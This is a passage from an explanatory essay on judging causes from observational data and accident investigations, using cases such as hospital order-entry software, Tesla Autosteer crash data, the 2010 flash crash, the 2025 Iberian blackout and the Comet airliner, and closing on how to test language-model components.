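A bad year can prompt the decision to buy the service. Suppose the adopters normally made 10 errors per 10,000 orders and bought it after an unlucky year at 12. Without the service, their rate would probably have returned to 10, and the general decline of 2 would have lowered it to 8. Campbell and Stanley call the return to normal statistical regression. It affects any group selected for its extreme scores, and several earlier years of data will usually reveal it.

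The way people count errors may change along with the system. If the figures came from staff reports instead of auditors, and staff in the adopting hospitals began to report only four errors in five, a true rate of 10 would appear as 8. Software can also raise the count by logging mistakes that nobody wrote down on paper, so a hospital may look more dangerous even though it has become safer.

Finally, the change may affect the comparison group. If the other hospitals copied dosing rules from the adopters, and this caused half of their fall of 2, the true effect of the service would be 3. If the adopters had instead recruited their neighbours' best pharmacists, the comparison group would have done worse and the estimate would be too favourable.

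Campbell's later textbook with William Shadish and Thomas Cook, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, describes several additions to a time series that let investigators test some of these explanations. One is an outcome that the change should not affect. If patients' falls declined as much as medication errors did, better nursing would be a more likely cause than ordering software. Another is a set of groups that adopt the change at different times. If hospitals adopted the software on different dates over three years, and errors dropped in each hospital when it did so, no single outside event could explain all the drops.

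### Order entry in three children's hospitals

In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh tried to reduce deaths by introducing computerised physician order entry, in which doctors enter prescriptions and tests on a screen. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reports a higher death rate afterwards among children transferred from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the change 39 of 1,394 died, and in the five months after it 36 of 548 died. At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. After adjustment for other factors associated with death, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high with the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

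Two later studies had different results. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) reported no increase in deaths in the intensive care unit of Seattle Children's Hospital. *Decrease in hospital-wide mortality rate…* (Christopher Longhurst and colleagues, 2010) reported that the mortality rate fell at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California.

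| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Packard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Transferred from other hospitals | All in intensive care | All except obstetric |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Deaths per 100 patients before | 2.80 | 4.22 | 1.01 |
| Deaths per 100 patients after | 6.57 | 3.46 | 0.72 |

All three hospitals bought their systems from the same company, Cerner, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), an interview with Longhurst.

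Each of these is essentially a before-and-after comparison and has the weaknesses of that design. In Pittsburgh, the five months after the change ran from October to March, so winter illness might have explained the deaths. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) reports that Han's team checked this by comparing matching five-month periods and that the association remained.

Other changes made at the same time are harder to dismiss. The hospital introduced the system everywhere within six days. Staff could no longer write orders for a critically ill child who was still on the way, and had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) responded to the study in a letter, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized Physician Order Entry*, pointing out that the hospital had also moved the dispensing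 of medicines to a central pharmacy, changed people's roles, and increased the distance between doctors and nurses while orders were being written. The Hospitalist adds that the system lacked working order sets (ready-made groups of orders for common situations) and sometimes seemed to freeze. Han's team acknowledged that their design could not establish cause and effect.

Seattle's result is less reassuring than it first appears. Overall mortality in intensive care fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only 284 of the 2,533 patients had come from another hospital, as all of Pittsburgh's had. Among those 284, the death rate went from 9.6% to 6.29%, which fits 12 deaths among 125 children before the change and 10 among 159 after it. A rough calculation from those counts gives a range from a fall of about 70% in the death rate to a rise of nearly 50%. That range is too wide to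 show whether the system helped these children, although it excludes a doubling like Pittsburgh's.

At Packard, the adjusted death rate fell by 20%, or about 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. The confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 40%, or from one or two fewer deaths to about 70. Longhurst's team partly allowed for outside trends by comparing the hospital's deaths with the number expected from a database of 42 similar hospitals. But Longhurst told Stanford Medicine (2010) that the result was a correlation. During the same period, the hospital had changed staffing in intensive care, set up rapid response teams for patients who suddenly got worse, and started a training programme for new nurses. It was also treating sicker patients, which would have tended to hide an improvement.

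The Packard result also calls for caution because of how it came to be published. Longhurst explained in the interview that the hospital had been tracking deaths on a dashboard for its board because of what had happened in Pittsburgh. His team decided to write up the results once they had 18 months of data showing a decline. That was natural, but hospitals that see no change have less reason to publish, so published results will tend to look better than the experience of hospitals in general.

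### The software or its introduction?

In Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, seven specialists judged the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "not contradictory, but almost non-comparable". They attributed much of the difference to how the hospitals had designed and introduced their systems. Longhurst likewise said that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it".

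All three hospitals got their software from Cerner, which is some evidence that a careful introduction made the difference. If the product were deadly in itself, Seattle should have seen more deaths too. But the hospitals did not use identical software. Packard's staff modified theirs extensively and installed it five years after Pittsburgh did. The hospitals also differed in their patients, staff and buildings, so three cases can't show that the introduction was responsible. That explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it.

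Longhurst's figures suggest that electronic ordering might save lives by speeding up treatment. With Packard's system, urgent medicines, scans and laboratory results arrived sooner after a doctor ordered them. Harm from medicines, which was already rare there, did not change significantly, although preventing medication errors is the usual justification for electronic ordering. Pittsburgh's new rules probably slowed the same steps for transferred children. If speed is the mechanism, the two results are consistent, and a hospital should ask how long its sickest patients will wait for their first dose, whichever product it buys.

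Shadish, Cook and Campbell point out that a match can start a forest fire only if there are dry leaves and oxygen, and that other things can start one too. They also describe a cancer drug, Endostatin, whose effect other respected laboratories could not reproduce until their scientists visited the original laboratory and learned how to make, transport and store it. Ordering software is likewise one part of a combination, and these studies measured the effect of the whole combination in each hospital.

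According to Longhurst, the extra deaths in Pittsburgh all occurred in the first three months, and the hospital later reversed the increase. That would suggest that the transition was the danger. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) looked for harm during the transition in 17 American hospitals that introduced electronic records in 2011 and 2012, with 399 nearby hospitals as a comparison group. In the 17 hospitals, the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 19.9% to 19.0%, a statistically significant improvement. Relative to the comparison group, though, there was no significant change in readmissions, deaths or safety problems. Without that group, the new records would have appeared to reduce readmissions, though they probably didn't cause the fall.

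This is good evidence that transitions are not usually disastrous. But the patients were on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, and an average over 17 hospitals could hide one where things went badly. Campbell and Stanley suggest that when competent observers strongly disagree, each has probably seen something true. That seems to apply here, since the same kind of system can be followed by more deaths in one hospital and fewer in another.

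### Tesla's Autosteer and the missing miles

In January 2017 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported that Teslas had almost 40% fewer crashes per mile after the company installed Autosteer, software that helps steer the car while the driver supervises. The agency had investigated Tesla's driver assistance after a fatal crash in Florida. It counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, and their rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, as Electrek reported.

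NHTSA did not publish the data. Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistical consultancy, requested them in February 2017, sued that June and received them in November 2018. Its reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), found that the result depended on how the agency had treated missing mileage.

Dividing a car's miles into "before" and "after" requires the odometer reading at installation. Tesla had supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. The division was exact where the two readings were the same, which was true for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. The table covers these cars and nearly all the others. Rates are airbag crashes per million miles, calculated from the agency's counts.

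| Mileage information | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Rate before | Crashes after | Million miles after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation mileage known | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 0.76 | 64 | 52.8 | 1.21 |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 1.59 | 45 | 63.2 | 0.71 |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | – | 46 | 78.4 | 0.59 |
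| Neither reading, treated as sold with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | – | 32 | 41.5 | 0.77 |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 1.33 | 192 | 235.9 | 0.81 |

The agency counted 18 crashes from before Autosteer in cars for which it counted no miles from that period. Leaving out just those crashes lowers the earlier rate from 1.33 to 1.05 and removes more than half of the apparent improvement.

The 8,881 cars with a gap between readings drove a total of about 59 million miles during those gaps, and the agency counted none of these miles in either period. The crash rate in this group rose from 0.44 to 0.71 if all those miles came before installation, but fell from 1.59 to 0.37 if they all came afterwards. The data therefore can't show whether the rate rose or fell. The gaps were largest among cars with few recorded miles before installation, which suggests that the agency mainly undercounted earlier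 driving and so overstated the earlier crash rate.

In the one group with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, but Quality Control Systems Corp. did not conclude that Autosteer had caused the increase. In its statistical model, cars driven further were, strangely, less likely to have had an airbag crash. Either the data were still inaccurate, or crashed cars had spent time off the road for repairs. The cars in this group also included those wrecked after receiving the software but not those wrecked before they could receive it. Campbell and Stanley list such uneven losses among their threats to validity, and in this case the losses would make the earlier period look safer than it was.

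In *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (2019), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop tried to correct the full data. He estimated the missing early miles from the crash rate in the complete group and subtracted them from the later total. This gave about 0.93 crashes per million miles after Autosteer was installed. The complete group's rate before installation was 0.76, or up to about 0.90 allowing for chance. He concluded that Autosteer probably made little or no difference. His correction assumes that the 5,714 cars in the complete group were typical, which nobody has shown.

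Even with perfect mileage data, the comparison would have had a confounder. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had become standard on these cars before Autosteer arrived, so all of the "after" miles but only some of the "before" miles were driven with them. The Drive notes that an insurance institute had found that such features reduced frontal collisions by 40%, about as much as the fall that NHTSA reported. Quality Control Systems Corp. pointed out a natural comparison group, the same Tesla models from the same years whose owners had not bought the Autopilot package. A difference-in-differences analysis could have used these cars to subtract the effect of automatic braking, but NHTSA had asked Tesla only about cars with the package.

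NHTSA's rates also covered every mile after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autosteer. They might indicate whether cars with Autosteer crash less often, but not whether a car is safer while Autosteer is steering. When the reanalysis appeared, NHTSA said it was reviewing it, according to Autocar Professional's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

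Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. The taxis have no "before" period, so the comparison depends on finding the right human crash rate.

Driverless taxis must be compared with human drivers on similar roads, because a national average includes motorways and country lanes where the taxis may never go. The benchmark also depends on which drivers it includes. The average covers people who are drunk or tired, so a taxi could be safer than average but no safer than a sober, attentive driver.

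Differences in reporting can distort a comparison as much as differences in roads. Human drivers often don't report minor collisions to the police, whereas a company can find most of its own in its cars' sensor records. The RAND figures in the previous section gave 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose the true number for human drivers was twice that, or 380, and a driverless fleet had 250 over the same distance and reported them all. The fleet's crash rate would look about 30% higher than the human rate when it was in fact about 30% lower. Analysts can adjust for unreported crashes, but the adjustment is itself an estimate. Crashes that set off an airbag or injure someone make a fairer comparison, because people are more likely to report them. Even then, outsiders need to be able to check the mileage, as the Autosteer dispute showed.

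Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries. Over 100 million miles, crashes at the 2013 national rates would cause about 77 reported injuries and one death. A fleet whose crashes caused only 40 reported injuries would be clearly safer by that measure. But a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of completing those miles without killing anyone, so the same miles can provide strong evidence about injuries and almost none about deaths.

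### From many hospitals to one

Combining studies gives a more precise average. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary healthcare settings* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 studies and pooled 42 of them. The odds of death with electronic records were 0.94 times the odds without them (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). If 20 in every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, that means about one fewer death per 1,000 patients. More than half of the 54 studies found no significant effect, and two, including the Pittsburgh study, found a significant increase in deaths.

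Lee, Kuo and Goodwin (2013), in *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals*, followed 708 hospitals for two years before and two years after the year each adopted electronic records, and found that adoption was associated with stays that were 0.11 days shorter. A study of a single hospital could not have detected an effect this small.

Pooling studies reduces the influence of chance but doesn't correct a bias they share. Only four of the 54 studies were randomised trials. If hospitals that adopt new records also tend to be improving for other reasons, many of the other 50 studies will have attributed some of that improvement to the records. The results also varied more than chance would explain, so the average doesn't describe every hospital. All the studies had appeared by 2022, so they concern older software than a service built on a language model.

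If a hospital choosing a system resembles those in the studies, it can reasonably expect that electronic records, introduced with the usual training and reorganisation, will not raise its death rate and may lower it slightly. It can't conclude that the software alone would have this effect, or that its own rollout will go as well as the average one. From Pittsburgh's experience, it also knows to check whether doctors will be able to order medicines for a patient who is still in the ambulance.

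Such comparisons are impractical for detecting the pharmacy queue fault. Suppose double doses of blood thinner occur four times a year in a typical large hospital, and a redesigned queue would halve that number. A difference-in-differences study with one year of data before the change and one year after would need nearly 30 hospitals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more if some hospitals have unusually good or bad years. Few hospitals would wait for that many others to take part before investigating a case in which one of their own patients received both drugs.

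## Why do rival explanations of a failure survive the investigation?

Suppose a patient at the hospital receives both blood thinners, and two engineers disagree about why. One thinks the pharmacy queue held back the cancellation of the old drug. The other thinks the language model misread the doctor's sentence and drafted the order for the new drug but no cancellation of the old one. These are rival explanations, meaning different causal accounts that fit the same observations.

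### Evidence that fits both accounts

Suppose a delayed cancellation would have led to a double dose with probability 0.9, and a misread sentence would have done so with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the accident multiplies the odds of a delayed cancellation over a misread sentence by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a delayed cancellation rises from 50% to 53%.

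An engineer who was 80% sure the queue was to blame is now 82% sure, while a colleague who was 80% sure the model was to blame is now 78% sure. Both reasoned correctly from the same accident, and they still disagree almost as much as before. Someone who started from even odds would need 25 independent accidents of this kind to become 95% sure of the queue.

An observation that is likely under only one of the two accounts would be much more useful. The database log should contain an instruction to stop the old drug if the queue was at fault, but not if the model was. Allowing for a few logging errors, suppose the probability of finding the instruction is 0.95 if the queue was at fault and 0.05 if the model was. Finding it would multiply the odds that the queue was at fault by 19, a shift as large as the 25 accidents would produce.

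If nobody kept the log, the engineers can't find out by rerunning the event, because the queue has cleared and the staff now know what went wrong. The engineers could fill the queue with invented orders and produce a double dose, but this would only show that the queue can cause one, which the second engineer never denied. They could also give the AI model the same sentence again, but it may respond differently. Similarly, no observation in the order-entry studies separated the effects of the software from the effects of how the hospitals introduced it.

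### Repairs made together

The hospital will probably act before the engineers agree. In one week it blocks the release of a second blood thinner, replaces the language model, hires a pharmacist, reorders the queue and retrains the nurses. Each change can be present or absent, so there are 2^5 = 32 combinations. From then on the hospital observes only the service with all five changes. It has an old record of the service with none, but it has never observed the other 30 combinations.

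If the double doses stop, the first engineer will credit the reordered queue and the second will credit the new model. Because the hospital can't tell which change worked, it may keep paying for four that do nothing or, worse, later drop the one that works.

Testing the five changes one at a time would take the hospital nearly four years. At four double doses a year, there is about a 5% chance of nine months passing without one even if a change does nothing, so each change would need a nine-month test. Patients would remain at risk during that time. Making all five changes at once is usually the right decision, even though it destroys evidence about which ones worked.

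Several hospitals together could recover some of this information. Eight hospitals could divide up the five changes so that each change is present in four hospitals and absent in four. For any two changes, two hospitals would have both, two only the first, two only the second and two neither. With so few hospitals and such rare errors, they would need years of data, but each year's data would help assess all five changes. A single hospital can record what each repair does. If the software blocks six releases of a second blood thinner in a year, the block is clearly catching something, but retraining leaves no such record.

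### Agreement and correctness

An organisation that has to act after an accident needs an explanation its members can share. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from rare events, and distinguishes the need to agree on an interpretation from the need for it to be correct. If everyone at the hospital comes to believe that the model misread the sentence, the staff can work together on a repair that leaves the queue in place. March and his co-authors found no method that guarantees either agreement or valid knowledge.

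The investigator's method also affects the answer. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, compared eight accident investigation manuals and found that each contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. They argue that the causes an investigation finds reflect these assumptions, and that the causes then typically become a list of specific problems to fix. Investigators will find the nurse who gave both drugs if their manual focuses on each person's actions, or the queue if it focuses on delays between departments.

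That conclusion seems plausible, but the study analysed manuals, not investigators at work. A direct test would give several teams the same accident file but different manuals, and compare their findings. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010), suggests that investigators' recommendations follow less closely from the causes they find than the manuals imply, because other considerations also influence the recommendations.

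Prior beliefs matter most when events are rare. Starbuck (2009), in *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, concludes that the content and strength of people's earlier beliefs influence their reactions more than anything else does. We should expect this even from people who reason perfectly, given the arithmetic above. People can also reinterpret an accident until it fits what they already thought. According to Reiman and Rollenhagen, people have explained major accidents in hindsight as consistent with the accepted theories of safety that those accidents contradicted, much as NASA's managers had come to regard damaged O-rings as normal before *Challenger*.

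Whoever caused an accident may have to pay for it, so each party also has a reason to prefer a cause outside its own control. Rerup and Zbaracki (2021), in *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, studied four groups of actors after the ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic in 1994. They call knowledge reliable if it is public, stable and shared, and valid if it helps people understand, predict and control events. The groups sometimes reached knowledge that was both, but more often their knowledge was only partly valid and partly reliable.

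Rerup and Zbaracki think conflict between the parties is essential to learning, because each pays attention to different parts of what happened. That is persuasive when someone can compare the parties' evidence. But a company that expects a lawsuit has as much reason to withhold its own records as to look for faults in its opponent's.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. According to an early rumour, a trader had caused the crash by typing "billion" instead of "million", but regulators found no sign of this.

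The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their joint account that September. They had records of trades and orders, and they interviewed the main participants. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

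High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon began trading them with one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Other buyers withdrew, and the price fell by over 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45 the exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.

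CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The second point is strong evidence against the simplest version of the regulators' account. If the size of the sale had been enough to bring the market down, the price should have kept falling as the fund sold the other 40,000 contracts. But the regulators had claimed only that the sale set off a collapse in a market already short of buyers, and CME's figures are consistent with that.

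Academics later disagreed about the traders and the state of the market. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (*The Flash Crash*, 2017) used records identifying the account behind every E-Mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the preceding days. They concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse. The finding is also consistent with the claim that the traders' usual behaviour is dangerous whenever other buyers are scarce.

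Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) calculated a measure of how one-sided trading had become, and reported that it was unusually high before prices collapsed. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) recalculated it and found that it peaked only after the crash. Even with a nearly complete record, the two teams disagreed about whether the supposed warning had come first, partly because they sorted trades into purchases and sales differently.

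A new explanation appeared in April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, at the request of the United States. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They said that on the day of the crash his program had kept up to $200 million of such orders in the E-Mini market, at times more than a fifth of all sell orders. Kirilenko and his co-authors had used a record of completed trades, which can't show cancelled orders.

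The CFTC alleged that Sarao had contributed to the imbalance that led to the crash. But he had used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed, and he switched off his program at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who analysed the orders as well as the trades, judged it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. They found the regulators' original account consistent with the data.

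Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. Neither charge required prosecutors to prove that he had caused the crash, so his conviction left open how much, if at all, his spoofing contributed to it.

Investigators largely agree about the order of events and the disappearance of buyers. Nobody knows whether prices would have collapsed that afternoon without the fund's sale, or whether the market would have absorbed the sale without Sarao's orders. Answering either question would require knowing how thousands of traders would have reacted to prices they never saw.

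### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after half past twelve on 28 April 2025. Within a day, people were blaming renewable energy, a cyberattack or a solar flare, as Science Feedback's *What caused Iberia's blackout* (2025) records. A year and a half later, the physical cause is much clearer than who was responsible.

Voltage in a grid depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally (Bialek 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). A power line absorbs less reactive power when it carries less current, so voltage tends to rise on lightly loaded lines.

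The times below come from Bialek and from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Voltage and power swing for about five minutes, driven by the controls of a renewable plant |
| 12:19 | Iberian generators swing against those of eastern Europe for about three minutes |
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
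| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

To calm the swings, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The swings stopped, but each step also raised the voltage. Generators then disconnected because the voltage was too high. Once disconnected, they no longer absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The steps did harm only because voltage control was weak, which makes this an interaction in the sense used earlier.

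In June 2025 the Spanish government reported that the system had too little capacity to control voltage, according to OKDIARIO's *Por qué hay que botar a Sánchez, quedan 19 días*, an article hostile to the prime minister. Red Eléctrica, the operator, had scheduled ten conventional power stations to help control voltage. When one became unavailable, the operator decided not to replace it for the middle of the day. The government also found that some plants had not responded properly to the rising voltage and that others had apparently disconnected when they should not have.

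Red Eléctrica said it had followed the rules and denied responsibility. In its report, published the same month, it pointed to power stations that had absorbed less reactive power than they should have. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers at UKERC, cites that report and says some of these stations underperformed, "perhaps critically so". It adds that Red Eléctrica had already identified another weakness, that renewable plants had no duty to control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

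The large generating companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. In June 2026 the president of their association, aelec, said that the operator had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the kind that conventional power stations provide, and had ignored repeated warnings of a structural weakness in voltage control (Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026)).

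ENTSO-E's expert panel, led by engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists the panel's 49 members, including one from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, the CNMC. All the members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres, regulators and ENTSO-E itself, so none represented the generating companies.

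The panel found faults on every side, although its membership might lead one to expect a report that favoured Red Eléctrica. Some conventional generators did not absorb reactive power as the rules required. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and a generator that fell short faced no financial penalty. Renewable plants followed the rules by absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output instead of responding to voltage. Many generators' protection settings did not match the requirements or the needs of the grid. Staff had to connect the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the capacity was connected. Spain's voltage limit of 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, left little margin before generators disconnected.

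The panel settled some disputes. Commentators had blamed a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in the frequency of the supply. The panel could test this by calculation because the two accounts disagreed about what extra inertia would have done. According to UKERC, the panel found that the Spanish and Portuguese grids would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe's even with much more inertia. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said that the problem was voltage control, whatever the type of generation.

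*Final blackout report by European operators* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) quotes several Spanish academics who say that other questions remain open. Miguel de Simón Martín of the University of León noted that the panel did not explain why some generators had failed to absorb enough reactive power. He also thought the exact role of the earlier swings was unclear, whereas Bialek treats their interaction with voltage as part of the direct cause. The owners of certain generators told the panel that they don't record disconnections, so some of the evidence was never collected. José Luis Domínguez-García of the research institute IREC said that the panel filled such gaps with a realistic simulation. That is reasonable, but a simulation can't show what a particular plant did if the plant behaved differently from the model.

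Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez went further than the evidence when he said in November 2026 that nuclear power would have done absolutely nothing to prevent the blackout (Telecinco, 2026). The finding about inertia doesn't establish this, because nuclear plants can also control voltage. Whether another nuclear plant would have helped depends on where it was and how well it performed.

Large sums depend on the answer. In June 2026 the CNMC had pending cases that could lead to fines of €558 million, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported in October that the regulator expected to close about fifty cases by March 2027 and would leave Red Eléctrica's until last. In November the oil company Repsol sued the generators Endesa, Iberdrola and Naturgy over the damage to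 its plants and made a joint claim against Red Eléctrica. By December the regulator had calculated its first fines, for minor infringements (El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026)).

These cases may end without resolving the dispute over what caused the failure. The regulator has to decide whether a company broke a rule, and a company can break a rule without affecting the outcome. A renewable plant could also have made matters worse while doing exactly what the rules required.

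A lack of further blackouts will not settle the dispute either. *The (Hopefully) Enlightening Blackout in Spain* (Batlle, Barruso and colleagues, 2025) describes how the government quickly approved long-delayed regulation and a plan to invest in the grid. The panel also recommended repairs for every factor it had identified. If Spain has no more blackouts of this kind, the operator and the generators can each say that the repair they wanted was the one that worked.

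### The Comet in the water tank

In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to enter service, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people aboard died. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets. A committee considered fire, engine failure, fatigue in the wings and several other causes, and thought fire the most likely. Engineers made about 60 modifications to deal with all of these, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people. The modifications had not protected the cabin against metal fatigue.

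Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, had his engineers put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then raised and lowered the cabin pressure, as repeated flights would, while jacks bent the wings. Compressed air would have blown the cabin apart when it failed, but water stores little energy because it hardly compresses, so the engineers could examine the damage.

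The test aircraft's cabin split from the corner of a window after about 1,230 pressurised flights and the equivalent of another 1,830 in testing. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Fatigue life varies a great deal between similar structures, so these figures were consistent with the fatigue explanation but did not prove it.

The Royal Navy had recovered much of the wreckage from the Elba accident, and investigators found signs of fatigue beside an opening in the cabin roof for a radio aerial. A fire could also have destroyed an aircraft in flight, but it would not have left a fatigue crack there. Tests in the tank had already shown that ordinary flights could split the cabin, and the wreckage was proof that this had happened off Elba. The sea was too deep to recover the wreckage from the Naples accident, so the court of inquiry concluded only that the same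 explanation appeared to apply.

De Havilland had tested the cabin before the accidents, and a section had survived about 16,000 pressure cycles. But the engineers had first loaded that section to twice its working pressure. This stretched the metal around the windows and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in an ordinary Comet. The company had as much at stake as the Spanish generators do, yet it accepted the new result and redesigned the aircraft.

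### When explanations converge

The Comet investigators had another aircraft of the same design that they could destroy. The failure came from one structure under loads they could reproduce, so they did not need to recreate the passengers, the weather or the airline. They also had a physical trace that would have differed depending on which explanation was right.

The Iberian investigators could not repeat the blackout, but the physics of power grids is well understood, so they could rule out some explanations by calculation, including the one based on inertia. Calculation helps most when equipment behaves as designed, and many generators did not. Better records from those generators would have narrowed the dispute at little cost. Joint exercises would also help, at least for restarting the grid. The CNMC found that power stations had passed tests of whether they could start without outside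 power, but that nobody had tested any of the rest of the process (Sur in English's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). During the blackout, some stations started but became unstable when they began to supply customers.

The investigators of the 2010 crash had excellent records, but they could not tell from them how traders would have behaved in other circumstances. No physical law predicts this, and traders who knew they were in a reconstruction would not risk their money in the same way.

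Some apparent disagreements can be resolved without evidence because the parties are naming different contributing causes of the same event. In the hospital, the double dose required both a long queue and a switch of drugs. Someone who blames the queue and someone who blames the switch can both be right, since removing either would have prevented it. To check, an investigator can ask each party what would have happened without the other's cause. If they give the same answer, they agree about the accident and differ only about which cause to repair or who should pay.

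By that test, the dispute over Sarao is real. The CFTC alleged that his orders contributed to the crash, while Aldrich and his co-authors think it highly unlikely that those orders could have caused it. The Iberian dispute is only partly real. The operator could have scheduled too few power stations and the power stations could also have absorbed too little reactive power. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *A Look Back at the Iberian Peninsula Blackout on April 28, 2025* (2026) concludes that everyone was partly to blame.

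But part of the disagreement is about how much reactive power the stations on duty would have absorbed if they had all followed the rules. Suppose the grid needed conventional stations to absorb 100 units, and they absorbed 80. If the rules required the stations on duty to absorb 110, Red Eléctrica is right that their compliance would have been enough. If the rules required only 90, the blackout would have happened even if every station had complied, and the generators are right that the operator scheduled too few stations. The actual calculation is harder because the amount needed changed from second to second and from place to place. Engineers can still estimate it from records of voltage and reactive power, if the companies kept those records and will share them.

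## What do AI components change?

The language model in the ordering service reads free text, which has no short list of factors. Models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible messages of 100 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^100 messages would remain. The hospital's engineers sorted these messages into four kinds of wording, but nobody has shown that the model handles all messages of one kind the same way.

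The same sentence can also produce different orders, because many services have the model choose each token partly at random. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for telling a real change in a model's behaviour from this chance variation. Suppose that for one wording, the model leaves out the cancellation in one run in 20. A single run would miss the fault 95% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it would require 59 runs. At one minute per run, running each of the hospital's 26 pairwise tests 59 times would take a little over a day instead of 26 minutes.

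### Does the interaction rule hold for trained models?

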